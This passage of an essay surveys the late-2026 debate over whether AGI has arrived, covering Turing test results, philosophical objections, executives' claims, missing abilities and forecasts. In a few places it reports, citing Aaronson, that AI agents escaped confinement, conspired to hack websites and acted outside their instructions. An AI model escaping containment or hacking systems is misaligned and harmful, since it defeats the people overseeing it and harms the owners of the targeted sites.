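The best-known result for the lowest tier comes from the same university. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the three-party version of Turing's game with 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. (Benjamin Bergen is not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the Nature comment.) An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes. Both tried to seem human, and the interrogator then had to pick the person. An interrogator guessing at random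 would pick the machine 50% of the time.

Jones and Bergen tested three language models and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Some of the models received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, plus background facts such as recent news. Others were also given the persona of a 19-year-old introvert who likes video games, uses slang and mostly answers in fewer than five words. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

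| System | Persona | Judged human, all games | Students | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | 17% | 25% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat the real person in 185 of 254 games. The result held in both groups, and Jones and Bergen call it the first robust evidence that any system passes Turing's original test. They don't think the need for a persona weakens the evidence, because a developer could train a model to behave that way all the time.

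Passing the Turing test is weaker evidence of intelligence. The persona prompt told the model to have no "expansive world knowledge" and not to pretend to any, so the model succeeded partly by appearing less capable. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it can write essays and ELIZA can only follow a script. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, ignorance was one of the more reliable signs that they were talking to a person. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests how humanlike a system is, and tests intelligence only indirectly. The case made by Chen and colleagues does not depend on this test alone, because it also includes an expert tier.

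### Replies to the standard objections

A common objection is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training text without understanding them. Chen and colleagues take this to imply that models must fail at truly new problems, so every new problem a model solves counts against the objection. A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, thought they had dismissed the objection too quickly. The commenter believed there are strong theoretical reasons to think that models only interpolate, filling in between examples they have seen, and never extrapolate beyond them. The commenter added that most human work, including science, is interpolation too.

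A second commenter doubted that the distinction is usable. When each example has only two measurements, a new case often falls within the region that the old ones enclose, but when each has thousands, a new case almost always falls outside it. Nearly everything a model does with new input is therefore technically extrapolation. This seems right, and it leaves the parrot objection without a clear test. The commenter was still less confident than Chen and colleagues, and preferred to ask whether a model's emotional understanding suffers because it lacks a body and a life of its own.

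Other critics say that models have no inner picture of the world they describe. Chen and colleagues reply that a world model takes "only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed". A language model that can say what happens to a glass when someone drops it on a pillow instead of a stone floor would meet this definition, at least for glasses. Ali Hasan, commenting on Daily Nous, objected that this ignores John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions well by following a rule book, without understanding the answers. People persuaded by Searle will say that a model can likewise make correct predictions about glasses without understanding them, while others will reply that the definition requires only an ability, which the room has.

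Chen and colleagues concede that the models do not set their own goals, and that even coding agents typically act only when a user starts a task, but they deny that this matters. They argue that the Oracle of Delphi, if it really answered every question correctly, would be intelligent even though it spoke only when asked. Will Conner, who says he is no expert, thought this argument far too hasty. On one serious view, a generally intelligent system must carry knowledge from one domain to another, form new goals in new situations, and pursue them adaptively. If that is correct, the oracle would be a source of accurate answers but not generally intelligent, and the example assumes this view is false without showing why.

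Another commenter asked about experiments in which models seem to pursue their own aims, and was told that a chatbot saying "Free me!" has only produced text. That answer is less convincing now, because agents have since acted outside their instructions on real computer systems. Those incidents don't settle whether the agents formed new goals or pursued their old ones recklessly, and Conner's condition depends on which it was. In any case, the concession about goals limits what the argument can show. OpenAI's charter requires "highly autonomous systems", so Chen and colleagues could be entirely right without AGI in the charter's sense having arrived.

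Chen and colleagues argue that demanding a body is an "anthropocentric bias". They point out that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's intelligence did not suffer because he communicated through text and synthesised speech. Daniel Story noticed that their definition had changed. They start from the common idea of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, which already takes humans as the measure, and some of those tasks involve controlling a body. The alien might be intelligent and still not have AGI as they first defined it. Conner made the related point that they switch from "general intelligence" to "intelligence" when they discuss the alien. He added that Hawking did have a body, and that critics usually want a system that adapts to feedback from its surroundings.

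Story's objection is correct, but the flaw it identifies is easy to fix. Morris et al. and Hendrycks et al. exclude physical tasks from their definitions. With the same exclusion, the Nature argument is consistent, but its conclusion is narrower.

Elisa Freschi's sharpest comments were on the replies about errors and learning. Chen and colleagues compare the falsehoods that models produce to human false memories and illusions, which people also assert with confidence. Freschi answered that the likeness lies mostly in the word "hallucination", because models make kinds of mistakes that people don't. Another commenter said that a philosophy professor can usually tell you where their knowledge runs out, and you can check whether their errors cluster there. The comparison with human memory addresses how often a system errs, but not the separate matter of how well it recognizes the limits of its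 knowledge. GPT-6.2 Astra's readiness to guess suggests that recognizing those limits was still a problem in November 2026.

Models also need far more examples than children do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one. Freschi thought the gap between an infant's experience and a model's training data was too large for this analogy. In his view, the simplest explanation is that the baby recognises a pattern while the model accumulates examples. The analogy also concerns only finished skill, so it cannot persuade anyone who, like ARC Prize, defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns.

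Some philosophers were receptive. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini wrote on Leiter Reports that the conclusion had been true for more than two years, and Martin Peterson found the comment convincing. But one reader there thought the bar was too low, given how much data, memory and energy a model uses. The reader likened the claim to comparing a cannonball's path with a bird's and announcing that "we achieved flight". That is a fair criticism of the models' efficiency, but it doesn't change what they can do.

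### Whether behaviour can settle it

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to inferring intelligence from behaviour. In principle, a machine could pass any typed test by looking up its replies in a table that lists every possible conversation up to a given point, each with a sensible next reply. Nobody would call that machine intelligent; the intelligence would belong to the people who filled in the table.

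No one could build a system that stores a reply to every possible message. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, a message could have up to 300 characters. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27³⁰⁰ possible messages of that length, or about 10⁴²⁹, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin regards the size as irrelevant because good output does not logically guarantee intelligence. Once that is granted, how large an unintelligent system must be to produce good output is an open question, and he thinks language models show that it can be fairly small.

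The first half of this objection is hard to dispute, but the second half assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is what the argument was supposed to show. The table works because somebody has already worked out every answer. Nobody has done that for a language model, whose weights take up a minute fraction of the space the table would need, so the model has to produce its own answer to a question that no one has answered before. Chen and colleagues also wrote that no single test is definitive and that evidence accumulates; they never claimed a logical guarantee.

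Maudlin's better argument is that humanlike text from a language model is weaker evidence of intelligence than the same text from a person without a phone, because we know that engineers built the models to produce humanlike text. In the same way, a shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but a glance is no longer enough once the shopper learns that skilled people have spent years making imitation fruit and that some may be on the shelf.

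Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who are on the other side, give the example of a law exam. When a person passes one, we assume they have a range of related abilities that the exam did not test, but we can't assume this of a model that developers have tuned to that type of question. This is a difficulty for the fifth step of the Nature argument, because the same score can support a weaker conclusion about a machine than about a person, even when we apply the same standard to both. More varied tests on unfamiliar tasks could supply the missing evidence, but Maudlin would not accept it. When a commenter asked whether any performance, however good, could persuade him by itself, he said no. His objection is prescriptive in the sense of the 2023 essay, and no future benchmark can answer it.

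Vannacci (2026) made a similar argument in *AI and the human mind*, a correspondence in Nature. He argued that Chen and colleagues treat both people and models as black boxes, although only people are. Engineers designed language models and know that they work by "statistical optimization of token prediction", where a token is a word or part of one. In his view, that mechanism explains what the models do without any appeal to intelligence. We have no such alternative explanation for people. AGI remains possible, he wrote, but establishing it would require behaviour that a system's known mechanism cannot fully explain.

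There are two problems with this. Training by prediction explains how the network got its weights, but not much about how those weights produce a correct proof or a good translation. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, told Johnson that "we lack a detailed account" of how the abilities emerged. Vannacci's condition also seems impossible to meet, because a machine's mechanism will account for everything the machine does. The same is presumably true of the brain, and a complete neuroscience would not show that nobody had ever been intelligent. Vannacci can reply that people need no proof because the concept of intelligence comes from them, but this defends the human case without giving a reason to exclude the machine.

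### Moving the goalposts

Those who believe AGI has arrived often suspect that no result would satisfy the sceptics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, describes a "neverending shell game" in which people deny that AI will do something, say after it has done so that they never doubted it, and then name a new feat that would really change their minds. Twenty years ago, he recalls, even cautious colleagues would have agreed that they should be alarmed by AI agents escaping confinement and conspiring to hack websites, and by machines solving great open problems in mathematics. Both have since happened. As a test of honesty, he proposes imagining the news of September 2026 sent back to 2006 and asking what one would have made of it then.

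Aaronson includes himself among those who were wrong. He is writing about the start of a "Singularity", a runaway acceleration of technology, rather than any definition of AGI. He notes that he still unloads his own dishwasher. His evidence is strongest on how far the best systems have come and shows little about how evenly their abilities are spread.

The complaint is fair against anyone who named a test in advance and dropped it when a machine passed. It doesn't apply to Maudlin, who rejects every test of output on principle and points out that his objection is as old as the Turing test. Sometimes the way a machine passes a test also shows that the test was poor. GPT-4o's tie with ELIZA is a good reason to want something other than five minutes of small talk, whatever one thinks about AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves say that people should amend an insufficient test. But a sceptic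 has to say beforehand what result would be enough, to keep such changes from becoming Aaronson's shell game.

### Brockman and Huang

The most widely reported claims that AGI has arrived came from executives. At a briefing before the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reproduces these words from the technology site The New Stack. Brockman suggested that people might later date the arrival of AGI to a particular model and, according to Slashdot's *'Welcome to the AGI Era,' OpenAI Says As GPT-6 Astra Debuts* (2026), added, "I think it might be about this model". He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era." AGI Society also quotes him as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there", but the interview it cites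 does not contain the sentence.

Someone asked Brockman whether this was a formal declaration by OpenAI. He replied that the term AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which does not amount to a yes. Several reports made his position sound firmer, including Constantin's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that OpenAI's official account did not use the term.

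Brockman was vaguer still in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. "In some ways I would say we're into the AGI era now," he said. He called the concept "blurry" and said the model that crosses most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next. It is unclear which definition he had in mind. The Next Web says that he used the one in OpenAI's charter, but gives it as systems generally smarter than humans, which is not the charter's wording. AGI Society found no definition in his remarks. The closest he came to a criterion was a system that can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs, whether it remembers things in its weights or in a file of notes. Hendrycks and colleagues would count the file as a workaround for a missing ability.

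The contract partly explains why the word is now used more freely. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in October 2025 that Microsoft would keep special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI said it had reached AGI, and that a panel of experts would have to verify any such statement. By September 2026, according to Brockman, the word no longer had that legal effect. Brockman was launching a product at the time, and Siegler concluded that the word had become a marketing term.

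Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived", without defining the term. He congratulated OpenAI and promised "400K GPUs coming online next", meaning Nvidia's chips. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February.

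A claim can be true even if the person making it stands to gain from it, as The Next Web also says of Huang. Brockman has inside knowledge of the model, so his opinion has some value as testimony. ARC Prize, whose puzzles produced one of the scores OpenAI advertised, said on launch day that it was not claiming AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was not there yet.

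## The case that something is still missing

Few sceptics still call language models narrow. In *Do we already have AGI?*, an essay from early 2026, Benjamin Todd describes them as impressively general but not yet AGI, because they are superhuman at some mental tasks and worse than almost everyone at others. OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who speaks of an "AGI era", also calls the technology "very jagged", as quoted by R&D World. They disagree about whether any of the missing abilities matters enough to withhold the name. Several of the sceptics' lists of missing abilities are older than the current models, and some items are out of date.

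Earlier doubts were often about the method. Most researchers surveyed by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2025 doubted that scaling (larger models, more data and more computing power) would be enough to reach AGI. The survey predates the models of 2026. Developers have also added other methods, such as training models to reason in steps, so the doubters could be right about scaling even if AGI arrived soon afterwards. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning known for arguing that computing power beats clever design, has also sided with Gary Marcus on the limits of language models.

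### Lasting memory

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for memory storage because developers freeze a model's weights when training ends, as *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) explains. Nothing the model encounters in use changes those weights. Unlike a new employee, who can remember Monday's mistake on Friday, a model can avoid repeating a mistake only if a person or a program adds a reminder to the text it reads. Todd estimated early in 2026 that a model could learn from about a week of experience in this way. Khoja, who helped write the ten-ability definition, and Hiscott call this workaround a "capability contortion" that is impractical over weeks or months.

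Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave the industry's usual reply in August 2025. He said that models already learn from the text they are given, and that developers might train them to do this better, or even update their weights during use. Khoja and Hiscott are also fairly optimistic. They think most of the gaps in GPT-5's profile need only ordinary engineering, but that memory needs a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028. A model with no lasting memory cannot score above 90%, so reaching that score would require solving the memory problem by then.

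As of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, the model that prompted the claims of AGI, still did not retain what it learned from one run to the next. The consultancy Forrester believes that AGI is here, but even its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* concedes that what the model learned while playing unfamiliar games "dies with the run".

Some people reply that models already have the raw intelligence and only need the right software around them. Todd answers first that some of the gaps are in the raw skills, and second that if nobody has built the software, AGI has not arrived yet. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 count against the first answer in one case, because a better software harness was enough to bring the model close to a perfect score. The second answer still holds for memory that lasts for months.

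### Learning from little data

Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness objects to how the models learn. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole Internet or use vast computing power on the simplest query. It would be "much more compact than us", would have read far less, and would learn and reason better. This matters partly because a system that needs enormous numbers of examples may do badly where examples are scarce.

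No person could meet Bach's standard, because he describes a system that learns better than people do, and from less. That is a reasonable goal for AI research but an odd condition for matching human intelligence. A fairer test is whether a system can learn something new about as quickly as a person, and the evidence on that has changed a great deal. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. The model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it had devised.

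Astra was still trained on text beforehand. Bach's complaint about computing power also still partly holds, since the run cost $26,000 with the standard harness and $19,000 with the better one. But a sceptic can no longer say that language models always need far more practice than people to learn a new game.

### Original ideas

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, told Musser in September 2026 that he had been using Astra and that it did nothing he couldn't do himself. He said it was only faster, which let him get more done, and that it lacked a creative spark.

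Two months later Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Goertzel could hardly have done himself, even with more time. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the models produced 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Goertzel was talking about a different model, and he might say that the spark came from Alpöge. Even so, "nothing I couldn't do myself" is no longer a good description of what people can get from the best systems.

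Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. He argued that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work throughout, and that AGI would not have needed the mathematician. He also pointed out that the proof relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. The proof runs to 250,000 pages and, so far as Marcus had heard, introduced no new technique or concept.

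That last inference is too hasty, because most scientists need colleagues, and a doctoral student who needs a supervisor does not lack general intelligence. The need for Alpöge counts against AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, but not under every definition. Marcus's point about Lean is stronger. Lean can reject a faulty step immediately, and business and most of medicine have no equivalent. He had made a similar point in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026), about the mathematical results that OpenAI released in October. He allowed that the unreleased model behind them might be "a legitimate step toward AGI", or might only be good at exploiting a field where answers can be checked, and complained that OpenAI had disclosed too little to tell. His comparison of the Riemann proof with Deep Blue's victory at chess is less convincing, because Claude, unlike Deep Blue, can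 also do unrelated tasks such as drafting a contract.

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test of originality. According to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), a developer would give an AI only scientific knowledge from before 1901 and see whether it could work out, without hints, what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity and the explanation of the photoelectric effect. Hassabis regards high scores on fixed benchmarks as narrow optimisation by comparison.

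Almost every physicist alive in 1901 would have failed this test, so it sets a standard for genius rather than for ordinary human intelligence. A pass would be very strong evidence of original thought, but a failure would be hard to interpret. Today's models learn from far more text than people had written by 1901, so a model trained only on the older material might fail because it had too little data, not because it lacked originality.

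Hassabis does not think AGI has arrived, but he expects it sooner than he used to. He defines it as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. In April 2026 he thought it very likely within five years, and two months later he said three to five. In October he told the Wall Street Journal two to three years, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), and said he saw hard problems ahead but no impossible ones. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) gives the date as 2028 or perhaps 2029. His company had opened an institute in September on the premise that AGI is close (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). His view that AGI has not arrived carries some weight because he runs a direct competitor of OpenAI and could have made the same announcement about his own models. His forecast deserves more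 caution because predicting that AGI is close also helps his business.

### Models of the physical world

People know that an unsupported cup will fall long before they can explain why, and much of this knowledge never gets written down. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is among those who argue that AI may need more fundamental advances to acquire it. The objection still applies if the definition of AGI excludes physical work, because predicting what a cup will do is a mental task.

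In October 2025 Khoja and Hiscott cited good evidence for LeCun's view. Meta's IntPhys 2 tests how well models judge whether events in videos are physically plausible, and the best models did only slightly better than chance. But Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to fix this, partly because models were improving quickly at related tasks. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o (May 2024) scored 43.8% and GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%.

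They also suspected that poor vision caused some apparent failures of reasoning. On one visual IQ test, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text. An engineer found that enlarging the puzzles in an earlier version of ARC-AGI, without changing their logic, made the models do much worse, though a person would hardly notice the difference. If poor vision is the cause, improving it would close part of the gap without any new theory of intelligence.

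Astra has since shown that a language model can build a working model of an unfamiliar world if that world is small. Marcus, who had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it was "extraordinarily vindicating" to see OpenAI's product create them. He thought the key unknown was how robust the ability is. A puzzle game has a few exact rules, which a player can write down completely, whereas a kitchen has spills, slippery plates and children. LeCun's objection is about settings like the kitchen, so Astra's success with puzzle games does not answer it.

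### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Critics accuse Marcus of listing failures that the next model will fix. *My Bet*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a cycle in which objectors name tasks that supposedly require true intelligence, a bigger model does them, and the objectors find new ones. Its example is a set of easy problems that GPT-2 failed when Marcus tested it in January 2020. Another reply, *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, repeated some of his later tests on a newer reasoning model, which did not make the same errors. One of these tests was to add a column to a table with the number of vowels in each state's name.

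A bet with a fixed list avoids this problem. On 30 December 2024 Marcus made one with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, chose ten tasks:

1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow its plot twists, know when to laugh, and answer questions about the characters and their motives.
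2. Read a new novel and answer similar questions, including about what the text only implies.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, up to the standard of the New York Times, without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by talking to a user who is not an expert.
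7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, again almost alone.
9. Make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, again almost alone.
10. Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check.

Marcus and Brundage have bet on whether AI will be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. They think ordinary adults can do the first four tasks and experts can do the next two, while the last four are at the limit of what the most capable people can do. They left out physical tasks. A panel will decide whether each task is feasible at modest cost, which Marcus and Brundage suggest should mean about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Developers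 may tailor a system somewhat to a task, but ten entirely separate systems would not count. Both men agree that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

They did not say that a score of seven would show the opposite. This matters because an AI that could do everything except the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks would score only seven. To reach eight, it would have to do at least one of those three, which hardly any human ever will. One reader pointed this out under the original post, and Forrester rightly complained in September 2026 that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. A well-educated adult would lose this bet badly, so the list works better as a demanding proof of generality than as a minimum requirement. The first four tasks are much more relevant to whether AI has the breadth of an educated adult.

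As of 3 September 2026, Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. This fits his forecast, quoted in *2025 in AI predictions*, that no single system would manage more than four by the end of 2025. Forrester disputed the relevance of the tasks but offered no rival count.

Marcus is a party to the bet, and a count of zero seems harsh for at least two tasks. Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 comes close to meeting the fourth, although those games are small puzzles made for a test and the task says "almost any" game. The tenth now requires success on all 20 proofs, which must come from different areas of mathematics and rest on material already in formal libraries. The 17 million lines of Lean that machines have written make it hard to be confident that AI would fail. The bet is about what is feasible, and Marcus and Brundage say explicitly that a task should not count as a failure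 just because nobody has tried it. The count of zero may therefore be partly due to a lack of trials.

The prize-winning books and films look much further away. *hurtling through 2026*, one forecaster's check on earlier predictions, considers whether AI could turn a one-paragraph prompt into an original text adventure with ten hours of play, as good as an admired human-made one. The forecaster asked two language models whether this was possible yet and got a clear no from both. Models' answers are weak evidence about literary quality, but there is no obvious reason these would understate what AI can do.

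On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance soon after the bet began. Forecasts listed alongside it gave AI a 99% chance of reading novels reliably before 2030 and a 90% chance of translating arbitrary proofs. A forecaster can consistently expect both that AI will do most of the ordinary tasks and that Marcus will win.

### Whether one missing ability is enough

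If a future model could do everything an educated adult can except form lasting memories, that gap would not by itself show that the model lacked general intelligence, because the same standard would disqualify many people. Musser notes that people who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Severe amnesia is an even closer comparison, since some people with it can form almost no new lasting memories, and nobody takes this to mean that they have no general intelligence. Chen and colleagues, whose Nature comment credits models with the intelligence that individual people have, can therefore admit the memory gap and keep their conclusion.

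If the definition requires AGI to match an educated adult in every major ability, however, a single gap is enough to fail. The person with amnesia would fail too, which shows that someone can have general intelligence without meeting this definition of AGI. Khoja and Hiscott go further and suggest that a whole system is "arguably only as strong as its weakest link". This is true of work that depends on the weak link, such as looking after a client for a year, but not of proving a theorem in an afternoon.

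A model's gap can also be worse than a person's in two ways. First, people lack different abilities, so an office can still function when one person has a terrible memory, because colleagues can cover for them. Copies of a model all have the same gap, so they can't cover for one another in this way. Second, people can fix most of their gaps. An accountant who knows no Finnish can take lessons, but a model that retains nothing from its work has to wait for its developer to train it again. A lack of memory therefore matters more than a lack of Finnish or a poor sense of rhythm, because it stops the model from fixing its other gaps itself.

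Todd listed several gaps directly, so his case doesn't need that inference. Early in 2026 he thought models were worse than almost everyone at managing projects longer than a couple of days, navigating websites, dealing with people who try to cheat them, and judging how sure they should be. He also ranked them below human experts at original research, which is now the weakest item on his list, at least in mathematics. Astra's skill with unfamiliar games suggests that models have also become better at finding their way around a screen, though it isn't evidence that they can pilot a drone, another of his examples. Misjudged certainty is a bigger problem for some models than for others. Khoja and Hiscott reported in October 2025 that GPT-5 invented answers to more than 30% of the questions on one test, while Anthropic's Claude models came close to the human rate. Long projects depend on reliability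 as well as intelligence, and a mathematician was in charge of the Riemann proof, so it doesn't show that models can manage such projects alone. Todd's example of dealing with cheats was a model that runs a vending machine while a customer tries to scam it, and neither a puzzle game nor a proof checker tests that ability.

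## The view that there is no threshold to cross

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it hardly matters whether AGI has arrived, a question that both believers and sceptics consider important. Narayanan leads a team at Princeton University that studies how to evaluate AI agents. In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published the pair's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. A month later, in *AGI is not a milestone* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they argued that there is no level of ability at which the effects of AI suddenly change. They still expect those effects to be large. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says "We're not AI skeptics" and compares the scale of the change to the industrial revolution.

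### Why no sudden effects

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had an unmistakable goal, an explosion, and the bomb helped end the war quickly. They expect AGI to have neither such a clear milestone nor such an immediate effect. If a company announced AGI tomorrow, a hospital or a ministry would have no particular reason to do anything differently the next day.

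Their main reason is that adoption is slow. Before a model changes an industry, somebody has to turn it into a useful product, firms have to retrain staff and reorganise, and governments may have to change the law. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged below 3%, and it was extraordinary because it lasted so long. Workers also move to other tasks as machines make some cheap, which makes sudden mass unemployment less likely.

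Slow adoption also makes AGI hard to define. People care about AGI because of its presumed effects, but developers can test only the system itself. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients, which developers can't determine in a laboratory. Benchmarks avoid this problem, but developers can train for them without making anything useful. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could identify AGI only in retrospect, once they knew what it had done.

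The part about adoption has held up fairly well, with one exception in software development. In a note from September 2026, Narayanan says that many software companies and teams had gone, within about a year, from hoping that AI would write nearly all their code to having it do so. The theory might have led people to expect that change to take many years. He replies that the results for users are still unclear. Teams release software moderately faster, but they still need engineers and have new trouble with code quality, maintenance and burnout.

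Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea of a point beyond which people lose control. They distinguish capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which depends on the environment people design for it. A model that can plan a chemistry experiment has no power to run one until someone connects it to a laboratory. They expect business incentives, backed by regulation, to discourage firms from using AI without proper oversight.

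Events in 2026 weakened this argument. By Aaronson's account, AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, using their capability to gain power that nobody meant to give them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this calls for better containment, which they already recommend. But more capable agents are harder to contain, so power is less separate from capability than they suggest.

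### One line through uneven abilities

A related argument starts from how uneven AI's abilities are. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, said in February 2026 that AGI may not be the next big breakthrough because of this unevenness. Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we could well be in a world where AI already has these dangerous capabilities". If so, a government that waits for AGI before acting could be too late, because a model that is bad at running a shop may still be very good at helping a criminal. Bengio wants scientists to evaluate particular capabilities and risks.

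Narayanan and Kapoor use the uneven abilities of models to explain why well-informed people disagree about the same model. When OpenAI released o3 in spring 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor guess that the two sides had different kinds of work in mind. An agent with web access can play superhuman chess by downloading a chess engine, yet at the time nobody had released a useful agent for booking travel. Useful automation could therefore arrive in different sectors many years apart.

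This is a good argument against expecting one date for everything, but a weaker one against a demanding definition. A system that matched a well-educated adult at all ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues list would be remarkable, however far it exceeded people at some of them. Such a standard is still meaningful, although unevenness makes it slow to reach and probably means that much of the economic effect will come earlier.

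### Company leaders who dislike the term

Sam Altman of OpenAI called AGI a "ridiculous and meaningless" term in November 2023 and apologised for popularising it. According to Foundation Capital's *Decoding AGI*, he also said that there would be no milestone that everyone agrees has been passed. He has since called AGI "not a super-useful term", according to the Substack essay *Why there is no AGI*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI", and the company's president, Daniela Amodei, has called the idea of AGI outdated. The view of Microsoft's Satya Nadella is less clear. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, bases its claim on an interview remark that it admits was "subtle".

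Altman, Nadella and Amodei may well be right that there is no threshold to cross. Jasmine Sun, a writer with no AI model to sell, collected more than 20 definitions of AGI and related ideas alongside her essay *agi (disambiguation)*. But each of the three has something to gain from this view. Altman leads a company whose stated purpose is to build AGI, and if the term is meaningless, nobody can hold the company to a deadline. Until April 2026 Microsoft stood to lose valuable rights if AGI arrived, which gave Nadella a reason to doubt that it would. Amodei's substitute term lets him choose his own conditions, but they are fairly specific and include proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels, which makes it easier to check whether he was wrong.

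Companies can also have an incentive to declare that AGI has arrived. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor expected strong pressure to declare some future system AGI, because companies had promised it within a few years and part of their market value might depend on that promise. The announcements of September 2026 fit that expectation.

### The Microsoft and OpenAI clause

For almost seven years, a great deal of money depended on the definition of AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause's wording from July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI agreed to license it "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. The public definition of AGI was the one in OpenAI's charter, and according to *Why there is no AGI*, OpenAI's board could declare on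 its own that the company had achieved it.

A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI in terms of profit, The Information reported in December 2024. OpenAI would have achieved AGI when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This made some sense as a contract, since Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI's systems could earn what the early investors were owed. But the companies could still disagree about whether the systems had this ability, since any answer would be a forecast until the money had been earned.

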